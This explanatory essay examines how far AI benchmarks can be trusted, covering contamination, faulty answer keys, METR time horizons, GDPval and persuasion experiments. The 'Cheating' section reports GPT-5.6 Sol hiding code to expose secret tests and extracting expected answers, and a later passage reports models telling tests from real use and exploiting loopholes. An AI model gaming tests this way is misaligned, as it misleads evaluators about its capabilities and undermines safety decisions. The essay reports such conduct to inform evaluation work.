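OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified contains some of the clearest evidence of contamination in a major benchmark. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task: its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 could see the official fix and had 15 turns to get details from each model, while another model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. All three models could reproduce the official fix or the exact wording of the problem for at least some tasks. Gemini needed only a task's ID number to reproduce the changed line of code.

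Remembering material from training also helps models solve tasks that are otherwise close to impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't list as a requirement. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from the project's release notes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those tasks account for 6.2 percentage points of its score, about as much as the top score had risen in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI doesn't show that memory explains all 31. It also has a commercial interest in which benchmarks people trust, but anyone can check its examples against the public code.

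Private questions allow a more direct check when a developer has seen only some of them. If contamination is raising its model's score, the model should do better on the questions the developer has seen. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* made this comparison for Tier 4, where OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 private problems. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI had never seen, the reverse of what contamination would produce. On the easier tiers, OpenAI had all the problems but only some of the solutions, and the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant. These results are mildly reassuring, although Tier 4 has so few problems that only a large advantage would have shown up.

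### Correct answers marked wrong

OpenAI also investigated why models kept failing some SWE-bench Verified tasks. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too strict about how the solution was written. One set of tests required a function named `get_annotation`, which did not appear in the task, so correct solutions that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the task hadn't asked for. For example, a task in the mathematics library SymPy described one problem, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

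The 59.4% applies only to tasks that models often failed. About 82 tasks are therefore faulty, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, so a perfect programmer with no inside knowledge might score only about 84%. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so it must have passed around 50 of the faulty tasks. It either saw the hidden requirements in training or guessed them from the project's conventions, but we can't tell which from its score.

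OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. Top scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which AI agents and human engineers then reviewed separately. The agents, with a researcher making the final call, judged 200 of the 731 tasks broken (27.4%), and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

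Mathematicians' answer keys were no more reliable. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, which together made up 42% of the set. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 and removed 7. If none of those 19 problems could have earned a point, a mathematician who made no mistakes would have scored 62% on the original Tier 4.

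Removing the questions that a model answers correctly can raise a benchmark's error rate. Suppose experts write 1,000 questions, and 50 have a wrong official answer. A model answers 80% of the sound questions correctly and never gives the wrong official answer to a faulty one. Removing every question marked correct leaves 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, which raises the error rate from 5% to 21%. Humanity's Last Exam was filtered this way. Similarly, as models improve, faulty questions make up a growing share of those they still fail.

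### Passes that are not finished work

Tests can also be too lenient. Some SWE-bench Pro tests check so little of the requested feature that an incomplete fix passes. The human engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with the 4.1% that the AI agents found. Lenient tests help explain how a model could score 80.3% when about 30% of the tasks were broken. If every broken task had rejected correct work, scores above 70% would have been very hard to reach.

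Even thorough tests don't check whether code is readable or fits the rest of the project. Maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, can judge that. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) mentions audits in which maintainers judged SWE-bench solutions. In one, by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise their work after criticism. They might have done much better with one round of comments, but passing SWE-bench didn't mean that a repair was usable.

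A single attempt at each question is also a poor measure of reliability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy prompts, such as counting how many mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on single attempts, but only 85.8% on average when they had to succeed consistently across a family. Much of this drop is expected, because four independent answers that are each right 97% of the time will all be right only 89% of the time. The drop still matters to anyone who wants to leave a model unsupervised. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images, and extra reasoning time helped much less with images than with text.

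### What the score stands for

A benchmark with perfect questions and perfect marking could still have poor construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* found weaknesses of this kind in almost all of the 445 articles it reviewed. Riemer and Peter argue, much as Chollet did about chess, that passing the bar exam is a good sign that a human graduate will be a competent lawyer, but that a model may pass and still be unable to counsel a nervous client. They also note that mathematics makes up 41% of Humanity's Last Exam, so the total score is of little use to someone choosing a model for customer service. The exam's makers concede that a high score alone would not suggest that a model could do research independently.

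Riemer and Peter go further and argue that a test measures only an AI system's performance on that test. This seems too strong, because scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together, so a model's score on one is some guide to its score on another. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) also reports that models have improved on puzzles from a game Epoch has never disclosed, which developers are unlikely to have trained on. It is still unclear how far such transfer extends, especially to work that is hard to mark.

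### Why a score can be too low

A benchmark may also understate what a model can do for reasons other than faulty marking. Kapoor and colleagues list obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a CAPTCHA (a check that a website's visitor is human), a limit on the number of requests, or a button that malfunctions. In a single long trial, a person can clear the obstacle and let the agent continue, but nobody can do that across hundreds of automated runs.

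Cost also limits benchmarks. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $1,000 on one task, in which an agent built and published a phone app. At that price, a 500-task benchmark would cost $500,000 per model. Benchmark makers therefore choose shorter tasks and limit how much work a model can do on each one. FrontierMath allows a model one million tokens per problem, and once it has used 660,000, it must submit an answer in its next message. This limit may be too tight for problems that would take a mathematician several days.

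The number of attempts also changes the result. GPT-5 Pro solved six Tier 4 problems in each of two runs and eight different problems in total, which raised its score from 13% to 17%.

Two careful testers can get different scores for the same model. OpenAI's own FrontierMath scores for models such as o3 differed from Epoch AI's. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a stronger harness, allowed more computing, or tested on a different selection of problems. In January 2026, Epoch also found a fault in its marking program and had to re-mark old answers to one problem.

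### What many benchmarks show together

Despite these faults, benchmarks have advantages that other evidence lacks. Once the makers have paid for the questions, testing another model costs little. Anyone with access to the tasks can repeat the test, and every model gets the same ones. Kapoor and colleagues want more long real-world trials but accept that these can't cleanly rank models, because results can vary more between runs of one agent than between two agents.

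Combining many benchmarks also makes the flaws of any one less important. The Epoch Capabilities Index does this with a curve from the statistics of exams:

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how steeply scores rise with capability. It is the same type of curve as the Elo formula, with a benchmark in place of the opponent. Epoch estimates all the values together from many models' scores, so it can compare two models that never took the same test, provided that other models link them.

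Under this formula, the same improvement raises a model's score less when the benchmark is near saturation. On a made-up benchmark with D = 150 and a = 0.1, a model that improves from 150 to 160 raises its score from 50% to 73%. Improving from 190 to 200 raises it only from 98.2% to 99.3%, a difference that a few bad questions could hide.

According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, GPT-6 Astra led the overall index in September 2026 with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. The order depends on the subject. Astra scored 170 on an index built only from maths benchmarks, but on software engineering it scored 164, behind Fable 5.1 with 167. A firm choosing a model for programming could pick the wrong one if it looked only at the overall score.

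Epoch isn't sure why a single number works as well as it does. Models may have something like general intelligence, which helps on every test. Or companies may buy training data for each subject separately and make sure every release improves on all of them. In that case, the number would reflect what the companies spend money on and wouldn't predict much about a subject they had neglected.

Because the usual common factor is largely a stand-in for model size, Kearns built size into the statistical model. Size helps to predict several separate capabilities, and those capabilities predict the scores, with an allowance for measurement error. On a large collection of public benchmark results, this model fitted better than the usual factor model after adjusting for the complexity of each. It was also better than a rival method based on size trends at predicting scores on tasks left out of the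 fitting. This is a useful check on construct validity, because an estimate of a real ability should predict results on new tests of that ability. However, the new tests were still benchmark tasks rather than real-world work.

### Can a benchmark still rule anything out?

Developers also use benchmarks to argue that a model is safe to release because it can't do something dangerous. They choose a test that any model with that ability should pass, and if the model fails, they conclude that it lacks the ability. A pass doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, but it removes their evidence that it isn't. One concern is that models will soon pass every such test, and that if progress continued at the pace of early 2026, then by the middle of 2027 no benchmark made in 2026 or earlier could rule out a dangerous capability.

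The record so far gives the argument a good deal of support. Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from about 5% to saturation in 14 months, and harder replacements are slow and expensive to make. Just having two specialists attempt each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled work. By the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the model had saturated the company's tests of automated AI research, so Anthropic asked 16 of its own researchers whether the model could replace an entry-level colleague. They said no and may well have been right, but outsiders have less reason to trust a survey of employees than a test they can repeat.

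Taken literally, though, "no benchmark" is too strong. Epoch AI argued in May 2026 that only the old kind of benchmark is finished, the kind with text-only questions that are easy to mark and that experts can answer within hours. Makers can still write hard tests if they give up one of those features. For example, Epoch's staff laid out the parts of an IKEA product, gave models the manual and asked at which step each part is first used. Top models scored around 40% on this task, which seems to take a person less than half an hour. Makers can also use problems that no human has solved. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduced a set of 68 such problems in September.

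These tests don't help much with safety, because a model that mixes up furniture parts could still be very good at breaking into computers. A failed test can rule out a dangerous ability only if it measures something that the ability requires. Developers most need such tests in areas like cybersecurity, but OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on a benchmark called ExploitBench, so that test can no longer rule anything out for Astra.

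Repeated failure on a question doesn't always show that it is beyond a model's ability. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* tried to find the limit of what models could solve on the easier tiers. Models had solved 57% of the problems at least once. Epoch picked ten that GPT-5 had failed repeatedly and gave it 100 more attempts at each, for a total of 132 per problem, and it failed every time. For a sound problem, that would rule out a success rate above about 2% per attempt, at 95% confidence. But if the answer key is wrong, even a correct answer is marked as a failure. Epoch later found errors in more than 40% of the problems in those tiers, so faulty questions probably accounted for some of the apparent limit. Eight months later, Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected version. This doesn't refute Epoch's claim, which covered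 only the models of the day, but anyone who had relied on that limit for a safety decision would have needed a new estimate within months.

A model may also behave differently during a test than in real use. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A model that learned from its own attempts would cause a further problem, because it could fail a test before release and pass it a month later. Epoch checks for such learning with EBR-bench, in which a model repeatedly plays a long, campaign-style board game. By August 2026, models had shown little or no improvement with practice.

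## Tests built from paid work

The benchmarks in the last section don't show how much of a job a high-scoring model could do. Since 2025, several organisations have built tests from jobs instead. METR, the non-profit that audited SWE-bench, times professionals on software tasks and then checks how long a task AI can complete. Other testers collect documents, designs and videos that professionals were paid to make, and have people compare them with an AI system's work.

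### How METR measures a time horizon

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking the shell script from a list of four files, takes a person three seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and making a trading simulator run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

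1. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes at two hours and eight hours give a length of four hours.
2. An agent (an AI model that acts over many steps through tools) tries each task several times, with much the same instructions and tools as the people had. METR counts each run as a success or a failure.
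3. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, with the logarithm of task length on the horizontal axis and the chance of success on the vertical one.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

The curve has the same shape as the Elo formula:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t))),

where t is the length of the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon and β is how much the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), fall each time the task doubles in length.

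A horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

For example, Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on METR's original suite. The log-odds of success are 0 at 50% and ln 4, or 1.39, at 80%. Going from 27 to 289 minutes takes 3.42 doublings, so β, the drop in log-odds per doubling, is 1.39/3.42, or about 0.41. An eight-hour task is 0.73 doublings longer than 289 minutes, so its log-odds are −0.30 and the chance of success is 43%. The same calculation gives the chance of success for any other task length.

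| Task length for a skilled person | Predicted success of Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 90% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

### What a 50% horizon implies about reliability

The curve is very flat. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of almost five hours, yet it would fail one in five tasks that take a person 27 minutes. If we extend the curve to a 99% success rate, the horizon shrinks to about seven seconds. That figure is unreliable, because METR has too few very short tasks to measure it, and a handful of broken tasks would ruin the estimate.

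In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the writer and AI critic Gary Marcus objects that a graph of 50% success gives no information about reliable performance, and he considers unreliability the main weakness of these models. He is right that the 50% figure alone doesn't show what a firm could leave unsupervised. METR also publishes an 80% figure, which gives some indication. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days compared with every 207 for 50% horizons.

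Task length explains only part of an agent's failures, and much of the rest depends on the particular task. If an agent had the same small chance of going wrong in every minute of a task, a 50% success rate at 289 minutes would imply 94% at 27 minutes, but METR measured 80%. METR also found that GPT-5, whose horizon was about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer with one recurring task is therefore likely to find the agent either dependable or useless at it, and can learn which from a few trials.

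A flat curve also means that AI improves a little on tasks of every length, rather than suddenly mastering those just beyond its old limit. With a β of 0.41, doubling the horizon raises the chance of success by at most 10 percentage points, whatever the length of the task. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) looked for sudden jumps in AI performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government list of what each occupation does. It used over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers and found little sign of such jumps. AI mostly improved gradually across the whole range of tasks.

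### Whose hours

METR's scale is based on how long tasks take people who are new to the project. METR recommends thinking of them as new hires or freelancers. Kwa and colleagues checked how much this matters with a small set of real repairs to METR's own software. Contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the programmers who maintained the code, and the agents' results were in line with the contractors' times. At those ratios, a 289-minute task on METR's scale would take someone who knows the code well between 16 minutes and an hour.

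These people succeeded in only 286 of their 558 attempts at tasks longer than a minute, although some may have given up on tasks they could have finished. An agent that succeeds half the time looks less unreliable compared with them than with an imaginary professional who never fails.

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the sample of people is so small and biased, and the tasks so contrived, that we can learn almost nothing from the results about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. A computer has to be able to mark every task, no task involves working with anyone else, and mistakes seldom have serious consequences. METR itself had listed these differences from real work. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment or a limited resource. Agents did worse on the messier tasks than length alone would predict, but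 they improved at about the same rate on messier and tidier tasks. That evidence supports using the graph to follow the speed of progress, at least within software, but gives much less support to reading "five hours" as five hours of anyone's job.

### Why the measure broke down above 16 hours

GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds. METR's later estimates for leading models run as follows.

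| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

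The table's value for Opus 4.5 differs from the 289 minutes used above because METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January. The change raised the estimated horizon of GPT-5 by 55% and cut that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%. It also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. The measured speed of progress therefore depends somewhat on which tasks METR includes.

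The bigger problem was that METR was running out of tasks hard enough for the best agents to fail. To estimate an agent's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that. If an agent's success rate falls as slowly with task length as that of Opus 4.5, succeeding on 60% of 16-hour tasks instead of 50% raises its horizon from 16 hours to 32. If a suite had ten 16-hour tasks, the result of a single one would double or halve the estimate.

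The human times for the longest tasks were also weak, because METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the others. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, made both points about METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Her colleague David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy", and Lee (2026) concluded in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration early in the year was real. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that task suite.

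### Cheating: 11 hours or 270

GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) tested in June, exposed another difficulty. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. METR could treat those runs in three ways:

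- If cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule, the 50% horizon is 11.3 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- If METR discards the runs, the horizon is 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then have no data at all.
- If cheating counts as success, the horizon is over 270 hours.

The first figure probably understates capability, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. The last overstates software skill, because finding the answer in a hidden file doesn't require the work that the task was meant to involve. The middle figure avoids both errors but is based on too little data. METR considered none of them robust. It judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based mainly on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI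 also had the right to review METR's account before publication, though METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

### The November 2026 update

METR published a new version in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, test public models on work that bears on AI research and development. The new suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information as reporting that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Those figures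 are second-hand, and the lengths of the longest tasks are again estimates, so "a week" is approximate.

METR also added tasks that depend on judgement, and the models did badly on them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A computer can't mark either task by running a set of tests. Developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which works best where a computer can check them, so we'd expect weaker results on judgement. It is harder to say how much weaker, because many human applicants would also fail to design an evaluation that METR's staff considered useful.

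### Tasks inside AI companies

AI companies can also measure success on work that their own researchers hand to agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports estimated success rates by how long the task would have taken a person. From March to October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied by kind of work, at 79% for tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 35% for those that involved launching one.

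In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam uses such data to argue that METR's chart badly overstates what agents can do. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating METR's results to the newest models gives 80% horizons 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. He adds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% figure rose far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implies.

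Part of the gap comes from measuring human time differently. METR found that newcomers to a codebase take 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. If OpenAI's time estimates assume a researcher who knows the code, adjusting for this difference would shrink a 33-fold gap to between 2-fold and 7-fold. The messiness of real work plausibly explains the rest, although OpenAI's researchers also choose which tasks to delegate and may delegate harder ones as the agents improve.

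Fitting METR's formula to OpenAI's two bands, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as their midpoints, puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October. That is a doubling every five months, not much slower than METR's trend. But on the same fit, the 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16. The curve became flatter, so agents got much better at long tasks but remained almost as unreliable on short ones. The fit is crude because each curve has only two points, and the 80% values lie far outside the range of the data. Still, it suggests how METR and Naam could both be right about the pace, since METR usually quotes the 50% horizon and Naam looks at the 80% horizon.

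### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Software is unusual because a computer can check much of the work. Two tests from autumn 2025 cover other occupations and rely on human judges. OpenAI's GDPval is named after gross domestic product because its tasks come from the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief, an engineering drawing or a nursing care plan, and produced a finished version of each. Other experts in the same occupation then compared the professional's version with the AI system's, without knowing which was which, and chose the better one or called a tie.

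The Remote Labor Index, by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI agents on projects that freelancers had already done. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the projects came from 358 verified freelancers and include architecture, computer-aided design, animation, audio and web apps. An agent gets the client's brief and has to deliver the entire project. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compare the result with what a paid professional delivered, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good. The evaluators judge whether a paying client would accept the agent's work.

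| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, with 220 in the public set | 240 projects from 23 freelance fields |
| Human working time | about 7 hours on average | median 11.5 hours, average over 25 hours |
| What the judges decide | which of two unlabelled pieces of work is better | whether a client would accept the agent's work in place of the professional's |
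| Launch result | 47.6% wins or ties (Claude Opus 4.1, September 2025) | 2.5% (Manus, October 2025) |
| Later result | 83.0% wins or ties (GPT-5.4, March 2026) | 16.1% (July 2026) |

Scale AI gives the median working time for projects in the index. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* puts the total working time at more than 6,000 hours and the total price at more than $140,000. The average working time is over twice the median because a few projects are very large.

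OpenAI has since moved to a successor, GDPval v2, which it runs internally on longer projects in fields such as consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra. The gain shows that the newer model is better but not how either model compares with a professional, and outsiders can't check the result.

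### Why the launch results were so far apart

GPT-5 won or tied 38.8% of its comparisons on GDPval, while United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* reports that it completed 1.7% of the projects on the Remote Labor Index, or 4 of 240. Because the same model got both scores, differences between models don't explain the gap. Manus, the top scorer on the Remote Labor Index, completed 6 projects.

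The two percentages measure different things. If two equally good professionals competed on GDPval, each would win or tie half the time, or slightly more if there were any ties, so a score of 47.6% is close to parity. Noise in the grading also pulls GDPval scores towards the middle. Human graders agreed with each other only about 71% of the time, and if they had chosen at random, every system would have scored at least 50%. On the Remote Labor Index, by contrast, an agent whose projects all fall just short of what a client would accept scores zero.

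The work also differs, because most GDPval tasks end in a document, a spreadsheet or a set of slides, all of which language models are good at producing. A freelance project may need a 3D model, a soundtrack and a video that fit together, and the agent has to use several kinds of software and check the result by eye or ear. Many of the early failures were basic, with agents delivering incomplete work or files that did not open.

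GDPval prompts also make the work easier by including the reference files and spelling out what to produce. GPT-5 did worse when OpenAI shortened the prompts and left it to work out where the data was and how to approach the problem. Finding out what is wanted is a large part of many jobs, and GDPval mostly doesn't measure it. The freelance projects leave some of it out too, since each has a finished brief and a fixed end. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect scores on both tests to rise along with real usefulness, but they warn that even a high score wouldn't mean AI could take over a profession, because the tasks are too self-contained.

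*Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) reports that the highest rate of acceptable work on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in about nine months, or from 6 projects to about 39. The increase is too large to be chance, though the later rate has a margin of error of nearly 5 percentage points either way. Even the best agent's work was unacceptable on about five in six projects. The later rate is from July, before GPT-6 Astra and the models that followed it, so the best agents could probably do better by the end of the year.

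A smaller trial from November covers newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the work of her employer, Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, even though two of them lead its own capabilities index. Tasks from one research institute are a narrow sample, but they were a fair test of whether the models with the top general scores also do well at ordinary office work.

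### Working on a screen

Most agents in METR's suite type commands and read text. An agent that uses windows, menus and a mouse, as office workers do, has to interpret the screen image and click in the right place. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the time-horizon method to computer use of this kind and to self-driving. The trends were similarly exponential, but the horizons differed between fields.

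The best-known test of such work is OSWorld, a 2024 benchmark with 369 tasks in everyday programs such as browsers, spreadsheets and image editors. The agent sees screenshots and sends clicks and keystrokes. A script then checks the state of the computer, for example whether the right spreadsheet cells hold the right values. Computer-science students completed about 72% of the tasks, and the best model at launch completed 12%. By March 2026, GPT-5.4 had reached 75% on a corrected version. The students did not know all the programs well, so the model outscored capable newcomers rather than people who use the software daily.

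The successor, OSWorld 2.0, has two scores. Full completion is the share of tasks the agent got entirely right. The partial score also gives credit for tasks it got only partly right. An agent's partial score can never be lower than its full-completion score, and neither can be calculated from the other.

Suppose every task has 20 checks. Agent A passes each check 95% of the time, independently of the others. Agent B does half the tasks perfectly and can't start the rest.

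| | Partial score | Full completion |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 95% | 36% |
| Agent B | 50% | 50% |

Agent A leads by 45 points on partial score but trails by 14 on full completion. Anyone who compares one company's partial score with another's full-completion score could rank them wrongly, or mistake a change of measure for a year of progress. Which score matters depends on what happens to unfinished work. If a person will check and repair the draft, Agent A saves more labour. If the agent is filing invoices overnight, a form with 19 of its 20 fields correct may be worse than a blank one, because nobody knows it needs attention.

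The same problem arises in newer tests of office work. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a set of multi-step professional assignments, using the partial-credit measure. The lead may not hold when only fully completed assignments count. The two scores also cover different sets of tasks. Astra's includes all 122, but Fable's includes only 113 because the leaderboard excluded nine on which a fallback model was used. On another test, in which models answer questions from real spreadsheets and reports, OpenAI used a much stricter measure and counted a question only if Astra got it right in all five attempts. Astra scored 62.5%, which would correspond to about 91% on a single attempt if all the questions were equally hard.

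## Controlled experiments with human participants

Researchers run experiments on people to see what happens when a person deals with an AI system directly, either as the target of its arguments or as its partner on a job. Tests built from paid work don't show this, because they compare a system's output with a professional's.

### What random assignment adds

If programmers who use AI finish more work than those who don't, AI may have made them faster, or faster programmers may have adopted it first. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a software company where the early adopters were already submitting far more code than their colleagues before they used any AI tools. Simply comparing the two groups' output would have overstated the effect of AI.

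In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without AI. The two groups then differ in skill and motivation only by chance, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference in results chance is likely to produce. If the actual difference is larger than that, AI is the likely cause.

Some trials test whether AI outperforms people, while others test whether AI help improves people's results, an effect called uplift. A system that outperforms people may still provide no uplift. Suppose it diagnoses 90% of cases correctly and a doctor diagnoses 80%. If she accepts its answer only when it matches her own, she will still be right 80% of the time. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which making a system more accurate on its own could make the human-AI team perform worse, because people found it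 harder to predict when the system would be wrong.

### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test of whether AI beats people, in this case at persuasion. It reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI system that tried to persuade them, and then rated it again. Software assigned the partners at random, and nobody told participants whether theirs was human or AI. A control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political. A persuader's effect is how much further its partners' ratings moved than the control group's.

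| Human persuaders | Number | Effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a tournament of 1,154 online workers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The leads have a margin of error of about 1.5 points. The debaters chose the issues, had three weeks' notice and about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them spent eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Their persuasive effect rose by only one point, which could be chance. Across the first two experiments, even the best individual human was an estimated four points less persuasive than the AI average.

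The fourth experiment measured behaviour by giving participants a £1 bonus, any part of which they could donate to Save the Children after chatting with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude by 21.3 pence.

AI's lead seems to come mostly from speed. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI systems wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The limit also cut checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. The more claims a persuader made, the more people changed their minds, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

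The text format therefore matters a lot. The debaters' pace works out at 34 words a minute, far slower than speech, and the software stopped them from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply. In a spoken debate they would be several times faster, and AI would have to slow down to a pace that listeners could follow. The human persuaders also couldn't use their voices, faces or personal standing in text. The participants were strangers to them, so they couldn't draw on existing trust as a friend or family doctor could. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge these limits, though they cite studies in which video added little to the persuasive effect of text. Their results support calling AI superhuman at persuading strangers by text, compared with the experts they tested, but how it would do in face-to-face canvassing is unknown.

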